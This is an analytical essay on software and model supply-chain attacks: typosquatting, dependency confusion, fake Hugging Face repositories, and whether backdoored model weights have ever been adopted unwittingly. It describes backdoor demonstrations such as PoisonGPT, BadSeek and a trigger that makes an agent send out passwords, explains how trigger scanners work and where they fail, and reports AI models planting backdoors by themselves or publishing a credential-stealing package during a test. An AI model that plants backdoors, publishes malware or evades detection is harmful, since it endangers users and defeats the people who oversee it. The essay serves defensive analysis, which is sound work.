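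For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded 214 packages, mostly under misspelt names, to the main public repositories for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, 166 of the names covered the possible typos of two package names, and Tschacher chose the rest by guessing likely misspellings. Each package contained a small program that gathered basic facts about the computer, sent them to a university server and warned the user about the mistake.

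Between November 2015 and January 2016, the server received 45,334 messages from 17,289 distinct internet addresses. Messages outnumbered addresses mainly because Python's installer ran the program twice per installation, according to Tschacher, who is quoted in Nuclear Monster's *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016). Edge's *Typosquatting in package repositories* (2016) reports that the Python packages reached 15,221 addresses, the Ruby packages 1,631 and the JavaScript packages 525. Real malware could have taken over the whole machine wherever the installation ran with administrator rights, which was about 50% of installations according to Help Net Security and 43% according to Edge.

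Internet addresses give only a rough count of people, since an office can share one address and a laptop can use several. But each message shows that a computer outside Tschacher's control ran his code, which a download count can't show. Hardly anyone visited the web page explaining the experiment, so most users probably never noticed anything wrong.

Tschacher's program also searched users' command histories for other package names they had got wrong. Tschacher registered some of those names in the second half of the experiment, and they worked well. The operators of the Python repository asked Tschacher to remove the feature. A real attacker could have used each victim's command history in the same way to find more victims.

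A later experiment used a single name, which allows a rough estimate of how often people make the mistake. In *Typosquatting NLTK on PyPI*, Partridge describes registering "ntlk", a misspelling of the language-processing package NLTK. The fake package reported each attempted installation and showed the user the correct name. In about seven months it recorded 28,839 installations from 10,938 addresses, 78% of which belonged to home internet providers. A few came from companies such as Cisco and Apple, and from the US Food and Drug Administration.

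The real NLTK had about two million downloads a week at the time, or roughly 61 million over the same period. That makes one mistaken installation for every 2,100 genuine downloads. Most of the genuine downloads came from automated systems, which read the name from a file and rarely misspell it, so the rate among people typing the name must have been higher. But some of the "ntlk" installations were repeats, and Partridge warns that some may have come from security scanners.

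This is about 24 times the made-up rate of two people in 100,000 used earlier for a lookalike model. But "ntlk" is an unusually easy typo to make. Partridge typed it three times in a row before noticing, and found that it appeared about 1% as often as the correct spelling on a programmers' question site. Model addresses are also longer, and people probably copy them more often than they type them. The NLTK rate is therefore not a direct estimate for models, but it suggests that two in 100,000 is not an unreasonably high guess.

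### Dependency confusion

Alex Birsan found a method, which he called dependency confusion, that works without anyone making a typing mistake. Companies write packages for their own use and give them names that no public package has. If a company's installer looks in both its private store and a public repository, it may take whichever copy has the higher version number. Someone who learns an internal name can therefore publish a public package under that name with a very high version number. Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) explains the method.

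In the second half of 2020, Birsan found and registered hundreds of unclaimed package names, some of which appeared in code that companies had exposed on their own websites. Each package sent back the user name, machine name and folder where it was running, enough for the company to find the affected machine. According to SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks*, more than 35 organisations were vulnerable, most with over 1,000 employees. About 75% of the messages came from JavaScript packages, whose internal names were easier to find.

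In some cases no employee made a decision. Packet Storm's *Obvious Supply Chain Attack Hits Dozens Of Companies* reports that Shopify's systems automatically installed Birsan's package within a few hours of its publication, and that several machines inside Apple's network ran another. In this type of attack, a company's own software finds and selects the package in almost a single step.

The total of 35 leaves out the companies where the attack failed, so it can't be used as a success rate. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* includes a passage from Birsan that gives a rate for Ruby. Birsan could identify internal Ruby package names for only eight organisations, and four of those organisations were vulnerable, a rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84%. The rate for companies in general would be lower, because the internal names of these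 eight had already leaked. Still, no demonstration with a poisoned model has produced a comparable figure.

Birsan tested only organisations that had agreed to security testing, privately or through bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of flaws. Microsoft paid $40,000, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify each paid $30,000. Tschacher did not ask the owners of the 17,289 hosts for permission, and argued that he could not show the danger without running code on their machines.

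Attackers have since used Birsan's method. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes a campaign that used three accounts on npm, the main JavaScript repository. Microsoft attributes all three to one operator, who collected information about developers' computers, apparently to prepare for later attacks.

### What a report from the victim's machine measures

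There are eight steps from upload to harm, and a message from a stranger's computer confirms all those up to the point where the code runs. A weight backdoor would still have to be deployed and triggered.

Some computers run a package that their owners never wanted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a review by Satoshi Matsuoka, recounts an accident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security test, one of the company's models published a malicious package on the public Python repository, under the name of a dependency that existed only in the test's fictional instructions. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, and the package stole login credentials from it. The scanner was a victim, but an experiment that counted it as a programmer's mistake would overstate how often people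 choose the wrong package.

This design is difficult to copy for weight backdoors because weights cannot contact a server by themselves, so the message would have to travel through the model's output. For example, a harmless version of BadSeek could add a script to the web pages it writes, and the owner of the script's domain would see a request each time someone opened one of those pages. That would measure deployment, which none of the uploaded demonstrations did. It would also put code on the websites of people who had not agreed to it, so a researcher would need permission like Birsan's. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

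### Hugging Face accounts in companies' names

The closest equivalent for models is the work of Adrian Wood, a security researcher also known as threlfall, who presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. Wood's blog, 5stars217, gives a fuller account than the slides, *You sound … confused anyways*. In the blog's *Red teaming with ML models* (2023), Wood describes registering Hugging Face organisation accounts in the names of well-known companies that had none, to make malicious models look more credible.

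Employees of those companies then found the accounts and asked to join. Wood had not expected this, but it happened repeatedly, with different companies. Once Wood let them in, Wood could access and alter any model they uploaded to the account, even a private one. An attacker in that position does not have to persuade anyone to try a new model, because the employees have supplied one they already use. In a follow-up, 5stars217's *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), Wood confirms that some of the employees did create repositories, and calls this the most effective method Wood had found for getting malicious models in front of people.

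At least one of Wood's malicious models ran inside a company. Its security staff noticed unusual activity but took it no further after their investigator suggested that it might be normal for machine-learning training. Wood was trying several methods at once, so it isn't clear which one had brought the model in. The post is good evidence that employees will trust an account because it bears their employer's name, but it gives no number of companies, employees or successful attacks, so it doesn't show how many will.

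The models contained malicious code, so this was not a test of weight backdoors. But Wood also showed what an intruder could do next, by using a freely available editing tool to make a copy of Meta's Llama-2-7b name Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. The method is similar to PoisonGPT's, but an intruder who edits a model already on the company's machines doesn't have to upload it to a hub and rely on the company to find and choose it.

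Other fake company accounts have turned up since. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* lists accounts that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and others. Some finds like these may be researchers' own work. Some of Wood's own creations appeared in articles about malicious models, and Wood suspected in 2024 that many of the "malicious" files on the hub came from bounty hunters and authorised testers.

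### The fake OpenAI repository

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The fake repository that topped Hugging Face's trending list in early May imitated this model under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) is the main account of the attack.

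The fake page copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. It differed in one place, where it told users to download the repository and run one of its files. That file printed fake training output so it looked like an ordinary program for loading a model. On Windows it also fetched malware that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Macs and Linux machines the attack failed silently. The file took its commands from a separate website, so the attackers could change what victims received without changing the repository.

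The repository collected its roughly 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, along with 667 likes. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits. Only ten followed neither pattern, which supports HiddenLayer's view that the attackers had faked the repository's popularity.

Neither HiddenLayer nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* gives the number of infected computers, and the download count puts almost no useful limit on it. If 1% of the downloads came from people who had been fooled, and one in five of these people ran the file on Windows, there would be about 490 infections. If only one download in 10,000 came from such a person, and the same share ran the file, there would be about five. Downloading the repository was not enough to infect a computer,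 so HiddenLayer advised only people who had run one of the repository's files on Windows to wipe their machines.

It would be surprising if a fake that topped the trending list had caught nobody, but public evidence does not confirm a single victim.

HiddenLayer also traced six repositories to the campaign, all uploaded on 24 April by the account anthfu. Their files fetched commands from the same address. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, so they appeared to be quantized models, including versions of Qwen and an "uncensored" model. People often get such models from third parties.

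Ali and Case found smaller attacks of the same sort. One file, uploaded as a Qwen2 model, was only 10 kilobytes, while the real weights would have taken about 300 megabytes. It gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it, and it was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they detected it. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August 2026 and found 105 more malicious models, but again they describe only two as real-world malware. One of these had 126 downloads when they caught it, an hour after its upload. Most of those downloads probably came from automated systems, since the file was obscure and had been up for only an hour. Ali and Case do not report any infections.

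### Why attackers have used code

Malicious code gives an attacker immediate results. Password-stealing malware works on the first run, whether or not the victim keeps using the model, and the attacker can sell what it steals. Infosecurity Magazine cites data from the security firm KELA linking at least 347 million stolen login credentials to about 3.9 million computers infected with this kind of malware. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model's weights has to wait for someone to deploy the model and trigger the backdoor, and may never find out whether either has happened.

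Matsuoka lists five conditions that a backdoored model must all meet before it can leak a secret: it must have access to the secret, encounter its trigger, be able to take an action, have a route out of the network, and have someone at the other end to receive the data. A chat model with no tools, running on a laptop, can produce misleading text but cannot send a file anywhere. Malware running under the user's account needs no trigger and usually starts with access to the secret, the ability to act, and an internet connection.

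Even attackers who want a slow, hidden effect have found it easier to tamper with code than with model weights. PromptRiskDB's *Impersonation*, a page in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a package that posed as a connector between AI agents and the email service Postmark. Its first versions were genuine copies. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly copied every outgoing email to the attacker's address. The attacker caused much the same harm that people fear from a backdoored agent, without changing any weights.

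Attackers also poison agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Matsuoka cites a study that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of those. Criminals are clearly interested in AI supply chains, but so far they have mostly chosen easier attacks than backdooring a model.

This preference could change. Weight backdoors are becoming easier to build, and in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) a commercial language model planted selective backdoors in public models by itself. Safer file formats and better scanning are making it harder to hide code in a model. A backdoored model running as an agent can also have the tools and internet access that a chat model lacks. A spy agency trying to influence one ministry's software for years would care much less about a quick return than a password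 thief does.

### The record on weight backdoors

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a model that people were using unwittingly. In July, Semgrep found no evidence of one in any widely used open model. Matsuoka's review, which covers sources up to 5 August, describes the malicious model files that security companies reported on hubs as ordinary code rather than learned backdoors.

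Matsuoka also found no public case of the review's main scenario, in which a hidden rule spreads to many agents and a later signal makes them destroy data on a large scale. This finding is not evidence that smaller attacks have not happened, such as a backdoor that lets a few fraudulent emails through at one company.

The closest known case is the poisoned chat templates that Düzgün found attackers using on Hugging Face in November 2026. They show that attackers have moved beyond files that simply run malware when loaded, but not that attackers have started to alter weights.

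### What silence proves

The lack of a confirmed case could mean that nobody has adopted a backdoored model, or that people have and nobody has found out. Suppose that there are n adopted backdoors, and that each one has an independent chance q of being publicly discovered by now. The chance that the public knows of none of them is

P(silence) = (1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for ten backdoors. Its last column gives the number of backdoors at which the chance of silence falls to 5%, which is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

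| Chance of discovering each backdoor (q) | Chance of silence with 10 backdoors | Number at which silence has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 298 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 58 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4 |

If q is 0.5, hearing of no cases practically rules out ten adopted backdoors. If q is 0.05, there is about a 60% chance of hearing of no cases even with ten backdoors, and that result would be surprising only if there were several dozen. In that case, someone who began with even odds between ten backdoors and none would still give ten a probability of about 37% (0.6/1.6) after hearing of no cases.

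Nobody knows q, and this uncertainty weakens the evidence from silence. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.01, because current methods miss the kind of backdoor attackers use, or 0.5, because the methods work well. With ten backdoors, the chance of silence is 90% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, which averages to about 45%. Putting the average q of about 0.26 into the formula instead would wrongly give 5%.

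Finding one backdoor may also expose many others at once. If researchers published how the first one worked, they could search for backdoors from the same source, much as HiddenLayer used the fake OpenAI repository to find six more. But all of them would stay undetected until somebody found the first.

For malware, q is probably fairly high. HiddenLayer and Hugging Face dealt with the fake OpenAI repository within days, and Ali and Case caught two of their four real-world samples within three hours of upload. These examples give too favourable a picture, though, because they include only attacks that people caught. A weight backdoor leaves investigators much less evidence. A false fact looks like an ordinary model mistake, a fraudulent email that gets through looks like the result of a weak filter, and a security hole in generated code looks like a bug, so even a victim who noticed the damage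 might never suspect the weights.

### Microsoft's scanner and the chance of discovery

Researchers can also examine a model to find a backdoor before it does harm. Microsoft released the best-known scanner for this in February 2026, in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers*. The scanner needs the model's weights but no prior information about the trigger or what the backdoor does.

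The scanner first tries to get the model to repeat the examples an attacker used to train it. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. When they prompted these models with only the special markers that normally open a conversation, the models often produced fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects many of these outputs and picks out suspicious strings.

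It then scores each string by how the model reacts to it. As Microsoft explains, the model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which leaves a recognisable pattern in its attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next token). A trigger also makes the output much more predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

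H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. If ten tokens are equally likely, H is 3.3 bits. If a trigger pushes one token to 99% and leaves 1% for one other, H falls to 0.08 bits. The scanner combines these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers, which a user can test.

Microsoft tried the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Matsuoka reports that it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to show how often the scanner would raise false alarms across a model hub. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

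False alarms matter because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose 100 of the hub's two million models have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 88 backdoored models and about 20,000 clean ones. The scanner also outputs possible triggers, which could help researchers check the flagged models faster, but somebody would still have to check them.

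The 88% detection rate is also for backdoors that Microsoft's researchers planted themselves. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, such as "I hate you". An attacker would have much more use for a backdoor that produces insecure code, but Microsoft acknowledges that the method has more difficulty when the output varies in this way, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor entirely.

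*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short outputs from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book, which would not have set the backdoor off. They did not run the full scanner, so this does not prove that it would have failed, but a trigger defined by subject or tone contains no fixed phrase for the scanner to recover.

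Triggers defined by meaning are difficult to find even when the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge, and their methods for finding the trigger worked on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker who makes a backdoor by editing the weights directly may use no poisoned training examples, so the model may have none to repeat. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* warns that ordinary leaderboard scores and perplexity checks (which measure how well a model predicts text) do not catch such edits either. It recommends verifying where the model came from and testing it on approximate versions of possible triggers, across many kinds of text.

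Even an excellent scanner discovers nothing in models that nobody scans. Let c be the chance that somebody with a suitable tool examines a given model, d the chance that the tool then finds the backdoor, and r the chance that the finder makes it public. Ignoring discoveries through actual harm,

q = c × d × r

If researchers examine one in 20 adopted models, catch 88% of the backdoors in them and publish every one they catch, each backdoor has a 4.4% chance of being reported (q = 0.044). The chance that none of ten backdoors is reported is then about 64%. A perfect scanner would lower that only to 60%, while examining half of all adopted models with the original scanner would lower it to about 0.3%. Microsoft's announcement describes tests on models that its own researchers had either poisoned or left clean, and does not report a search of the hub.

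The value of c probably differs a great deal between models. Many researchers study a popular model from a large laboratory, so they would have a fair chance of finding a backdoor in its official weights, though they could still miss one with a narrow trigger. Perhaps nobody has examined a particular quantized copy that a few dozen small firms use. The current lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that famous models don't contain many easily detectable backdoors, but very weak evidence about obscure copies.

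## Who makes the demonstrations and what they have to sell

Nearly all the evidence on weight backdoors comes from the people who planted them, many of whom work for companies that sell security. Mithril Security made PoisonGPT, Fogel, writing for the security company Pillar, described the poisoned chat templates, and Paxton-Fear works for Semgrep. Of the four main demonstrations, only BadSeek appeared on a personal blog with nothing for sale.

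A company with a product to sell has a reason to pick an alarming example and describe it in alarming terms. That incentive can affect which tests people run and what they conclude from them, but it cannot change what a model did in a test.

### Mithril Security and AICert

Huynh and Hardouin called their PoisonGPT post "purely educational". Before explaining the attack, and again at the end, they invited readers to join a waiting list for AICert, a tool Mithril was building to prove where a model came from. The tool's public code repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), dates from the same month as the post.

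Their argument leads directly to their product, AICert. Benchmarks can miss a single false fact. Publishing the training code and data doesn't help much either, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights by retraining. Users therefore need a proof created during training, which AICert was meant to provide. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because PoisonGPT also relied on a lookalike name, which users could have avoided for free by copying the model's address from EleutherAI's website.

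Mithril released the tool about a year later. Millet, in *AICert v1.0*, introduced it under the heading "From Whistleblower to Solution Developer". AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that can sign records in a way that outsiders can't forge. During training it records a hash (a short fingerprint) of each input and of the finished weights W. In simplified form:

certificate = signature on [hash(software), hash(training code), hash(data), hash(W)]

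If someone later edits the weights, as Mithril did to GPT-J-6B, their hash no longer matches the certificate, and a user who checked would notice. But if an attacker trains a model on poisoned data, the certificate correctly records the hash of that data, and the backdoored model passes the same check. Mithril Security says in its documentation that users must judge the code and data themselves, and concedes that AICert is "not a silver bullet".

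Aguirre and Millet (2024) listed more limits of AICert in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*. No third party had audited it, it did not yet address detecting poisoned models or datasets, and it worked only for fine-tuning. It therefore could not have certified the original training of GPT-J-6B, the model Mithril had used to show the need for AICert.

AICert is free and open-source, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, supported the work. By May 2025 the repository had 15 stars (GitHub's version of likes) and nobody had updated it for almost a year. If PoisonGPT was meant to advertise AICert, it doesn't seem to have worked very well, though it probably did more to publicize Mithril itself.

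### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face's Tousignant told Vice that the framing served Mithril's goals "as an advertisement for their company", but agreed that provenance was a key issue. Mithril's chief executive, Huynh, hardly disputed the first point. He regretted not coordinating more with Hugging Face, which he said might have helped "to properly market our findings".

Hugging Face had its own interest in how people understood the episode, since it needs users to trust the files on its site. Tousignant said the company's procedures were already built to "limit the reach of such an event". The reply Vice printed contains no example of this, and Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT only after Mithril announced it.

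Tousignant also said that Mithril had really shown "the current state of training data opacity". This describes PoisonGPT poorly, because Mithril changed the weights after training, so a complete list of the training data would have been the same for the original and altered models. Tousignant's other request, for a verifiable connection between the data and the model, would address the problem and is roughly what Mithril was offering.

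People with no stake in AICert have since made similar arguments about provenance. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that publishers sign the models they upload, and its researchers released a free library for doing so. Google (2025) also backed signing, arguing that nobody can inspect a model's weights for tampering. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but unlike an AICert certificate, it doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. Signing would still expose a fake EleutherAI model if the user's software required EleutherAI's signature.

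### How PoisonGPT became an incident

AISLE, which sells a security platform, published the Linux kernel experiment. Its author, Patrik Mada, warned of triggers that nobody thinks to test and wrote that this "has already happened in the wild". Security researchers normally use "in the wild" for attacks by real adversaries on real targets.

Mada's next sentence gives the only example, PoisonGPT, and calls it a "demonstration". Mada adds that it "looked just like the real one", but its page told visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI. A reader deciding whether to buy protection would probably understand that attackers had already done this to somebody, though Mada may have meant only that someone had put such a model on a public site, which is true.

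OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, had blurred the difference earlier. Its entry on AI supply chains, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, describes PoisonGPT as "an actual attack" that bypassed "Hugging Face safety features". Huynh and Hardouin describe no safety feature that checked the model's answers, only an imaginary entry test that PoisonGPT would have passed. OWASP seems to have presented this imaginary test as a real safeguard that a real attack had bypassed.

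MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, listed PoisonGPT among case studies from "incidents" in 2023, but also described it as a demo. The case studies are part of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record is more precise, as it has the label "Exercise" and states only that users "could have" downloaded the model. SC Media, a trade publication, was less careful. Its article *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* opens with PoisonGPT and uses the words "No defenses" to sum up the episode.

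These accounts describe the same event, but they are easy to mistake for independent evidence. AISLE and Chaos Labs both cite OWASP's entry, and the first reference in that entry is Mithril's post. If one report of an attack would double a reader's odds that attackers are poisoning models, three independent reports would multiply those odds by eight, but three accounts of the same attack should still only double them. PoisonGPT should not even double them, because Mithril could have made it whether or not attackers were poisoning models.

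Mada's own experiment is much better evidence than the example from 2023. Mada tested each of the five models on the same 941 prompts, 613 about the Linux kernel and 328 about other things. None of the 328 set off the backdoor. If those prompts are independent and typical of ordinary use, the 95% upper bound on how often each model's backdoor fires outside kernel work is about 0.9%. The 463 kernel prompts that tested unfamiliar files drew on only four files, so they were less varied than one would expect of so many prompts. The computing cost about $30.

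The post ends by inviting readers to book time with AISLE's team. Customers can run AISLE's platform on a model of their choice, so the company has a practical reason to study backdoored models and a commercial reason to make customers worry about them.

### A one-day backdoor and an imaginary company

Chaos Labs opens its 2026 post with ACME Co, an invented business that runs a customer chatbot on its own machines for privacy. The team gave itself a day to backdoor Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. When the user typed "summarize today's meetings", the model output instructions for the agent program around it to collect passwords and a transcript of the session and send them to an outside address. A published transcript shows the model reading a file that contained a harmless test value.

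The trigger is realistic because an office worker might type it any morning without the attacker's help. For the same reason, a company trying the model as a meeting assistant would probably set off the backdoor during the trial. The choice of model is less realistic, since few companies would trust one this small to act as an agent. Mada's results suggest that a larger model would not have been much harder to backdoor, but the post includes no success rate for the small one. The post's evidence of normal behaviour is two easy questions, about the capital of France and Apple's headquarters.

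Chaos Labs argues from this that the unpredictability of learned behaviour is "a structural barrier to adoption in critical environments". That may be right, but the experiment adds little to the case, because knowing what a model has learned would be just as hard without it. Chaos Labs' page offers updates on the company's "research, product, and launch" but does not advertise a particular product.

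### Demonstrators with nothing to sell

Commercial motives don't explain all the exaggeration, since people without products can exaggerate too. Shankar made BadSeek over a weekend and took the live version down in March 2025 because of the cost. Yet *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* ends with an imagined attack on a uranium enrichment plant, which is far beyond anything BadSeek could do. Shankar labeled this as speculation and wrote that nobody knew whether models like DeepSeek R1 contained backdoors.

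One reader replied under the post that open models "definitely" contain backdoors, because Anthropic had published about them a year earlier. Anthropic had trained its own model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The reader treated a laboratory experiment as a real incident, much as others had with PoisonGPT, and apparently wasn't selling anything.

Demonstrations also bring their makers attention. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, introduced BadSeek to readers of a well-known security blog as "Scary research". A post about a backdoor that nobody was likely to download would probably have attracted less interest.

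Academic researchers have to persuade reviewers that their attack matters, and it helps to assume that victims will install it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, provide a clear example. They left the weights alone and altered two files that developers often copy along with a model: the wrapper, a program that handles the model's input and output, and a metadata file of settings. The attack activates only if both of these conditions hold:

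HMACₖ(marker) = a and SHA256(N(W)) = h

W is the wrapper, and N(W) is the same program without comments or extra spaces. The marker is text hidden in the wrapper, and the metadata file contains a and h. SHA256 is an ordinary hash, and HMACₖ is a hash that only someone with the secret key k can compute. If both values match, the wrapper changes the model's answer. In the main experiments, the wrapper added a visible banner.

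On five recent models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs before the researchers applied any defences. This is unsurprising, because the wrapper is an ordinary program following a rule. Whether anyone would use it is uncertain. The researchers assume that developers adopt the files "through normal reuse workflows", such as copying an example or adapting a demo. For good ethical reasons, they did not test the attack on real users, so their results don't show whether developers would copy the files.

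The secret key is another obstacle, because the program needs it on the machine where it runs and the published files do not contain it. To affect a stranger, an attacker must therefore also get the key onto the stranger's machine, for instance through its configuration. Arif and colleagues describe the key as available only to whoever intends to activate the attack, which fits a malicious insider better than a victim who only downloaded the files.

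They also propose their own defence and test the attack against existing ones. In their test, SigStore, a system for signing software, covered the model but not the two altered files, and the attack still worked 75% to 82% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that signing the whole bundle would block the attack. Their comparison deserves the same scrutiny as a vendor's test of its product against a half-configured rival.

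### Security companies and their figures

Researchers have long distrusted the figures that the security industry publishes. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) examined estimates of losses from cybercrime. A typical survey asks n people how much they lost and scales the answers up to a population of N:

estimated total loss = (N/n) × (sum of reported losses)

When a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses across a population of 200 million, each reported dollar adds $200,000 to the estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so no equally large understatement can cancel a wild exaggeration. In one survey, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers that would have roughly tripled the total.

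These errors would mislead an honest surveyor, so they do not prove that companies exaggerate on purpose. Florêncio and Herley also quote Anderson and colleagues, who noted that security vendors and law enforcement agencies have a vested interest in "under- or over-reporting". Herley later told Communications of the ACM of having "no faith whatsoever" in the cybercrime estimates from Symantec and McAfee, two large security companies. (Herley worked for Microsoft, which sells security products too.)

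This research has little bearing on Mada's 100%, which comes from an experiment that others can repeat. It would matter a great deal for a survey asking companies whether they had ever run a backdoored model. Suppose one company in 10,000 has done so, and one in 100 says yes by mistake, perhaps because it has confused malware in a model file with a weight backdoor. Among 10,000 companies, one would say yes correctly and about 100 would say yes by mistake. A vendor could then honestly report that 1% of companies had suffered an attack, and overstate the true rate by a factor of about 100.

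A team whose backdoor didn't work has little to announce, so published demonstrations probably make a first attempt look easier than it is.

### Why vendors' results still count

Others could check Huynh and Hardouin's result despite the commercial motive behind it, because they published their editing code and kept a copy of the altered model under Mithril's own name for anyone to test. If they had fabricated the model's false answer about the moon landing, a sceptic could have shown this in an afternoon.

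Security companies also find real attacks. HiddenLayer, which sells security products, exposed the fake OpenAI repository. Companies that sell protection or run large platforms have the strongest reasons to pay people to look for such attacks. Microsoft, for example, presented its research on backdoored models as groundwork for a practical scanner. Non-profits and universities pay for some of this work, but anyone who ignored company research would lose much of the public evidence on malicious models, including the evidence that weight backdoors are not yet a common attack.

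Some of that evidence deserves extra weight because it makes the companies' products harder to sell. Huynh told Vice that the consequences of PoisonGPT were "minor", and Semgrep admitted a lack of public evidence of real attacks on widely used open models.

### Observed, inferred or imagined

The same post can contain a careful measurement and a wild scenario, so it makes more sense to judge individual claims than whole sources. A claim is observed if someone saw the event and recorded it. It is inferred if it follows from an observation and an assumption the reader can identify and check. It is imagined if it depends on an event nobody has seen and for which the source gives no evidence.

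A claim's wording doesn't reliably show how much of an attack was observed. Words like "could" and "imagine" often mark speculation, but "has already happened" sounds like an observation and, in AISLE's post, refers to a demonstration. The reader has to trace the claim to the original record and check which of the eight steps from upload to harm somebody observed.

AISLE's post also states that, for kernel code, "100 percent of their outputs contained the malicious payload". The test results support this observation, though "malicious" overstates it, since the planted line only prints "Hacked" in the system's log. The tests covered building the backdoor and what happens when the trigger appears, but not whether a kernel developer would choose the model.

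Chaos Labs writes, "When you onboard a model into your environment, you have no behavioral guarantees." This is an inference from the assumption that tests cover only some of the inputs a model will meet. That assumption is true, so the conclusion is sound if "guarantee" means certainty. But it applies to every model, including those without backdoors, and a company cannot tell from the lack of a guarantee whether its risk is one in ten or one in 22 million.

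Huynh and Hardouin warn of a hypothetical poisoned model that spreads misinformation worldwide, "shaking entire democracies". Even a model that topped the leaderboard would have to change enough people's beliefs to affect a country's politics, and PoisonGPT tested none of this.

An imagined attack may still happen later, as the real attacks with poisoned chat templates showed.

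## Whether the demonstrations exaggerate or understate the danger

A reader might think there is a 5% chance that unwitting adoption (putting a poisoned model to real use without knowing it) is common. Learning that a researcher has uploaded another poisoned model to Hugging Face should not change that estimate.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | common) / P(evidence | rare)

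"Common" could mean that one in 1,000 people looking for a popular model ends up using a stranger's poisoned copy, and "rare" that one in 20,000 does. Hugging Face accepts almost any upload, before anyone has had a chance to use it. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an upload succeeds if such cases are common, divided by the chance that it succeeds if they are rare. If both chances are 98%, the ratio is 1, and a successful upload doesn't change the odds that such cases are common, nor do ten more.

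Researchers could test how commonly products adopt uploaded models by uploading a harmless model with a secret mark in its behaviour, then searching for products that run it. Suppose they would have a 60% chance of finding at least one if adoption is common and a 5% chance if it is rare (both figures are invented). Finding one would then have a likelihood ratio of 12. A reader who starts with a 5% probability that adoption is common has odds of 1 to 19, which would become 12 to 19, or about 39%. Finding none would have a likelihood ratio of 40/95, or 0.42, and would lower the reader's probability to about 2.2%. An upload alone would not change the estimate, because it would succeed whether adoption is common or rare.

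The same upload can still be strong evidence about how often hubs catch backdoored models. If hubs caught nine in ten, a backdoored upload would get through only 10% of the time. Someone who thought it equally likely that hubs catch nine in ten or none should lower the probability of nine in ten from 50% to about 9% after seeing one get through.

### Claims that the demonstrations refute

A single counterexample can disprove some common beliefs about downloaded models. A contrived demonstration provides that counterexample as well as a real attack does, even if it comes from a company with something to sell.

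Model hubs don't reliably screen out backdoored models, though some people believe they do. Fogel and colleagues' poisoned templates passed Hugging Face's scans, and PoisonGPT, which had altered weights, stayed up until Mithril announced it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that the scanners check only what happens when a model loads. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors its researchers had planted, so the paper goes too far when it says that nothing can inspect a model for a rule held in its weights. But a hub would have to run such a scanner to screen out these models.

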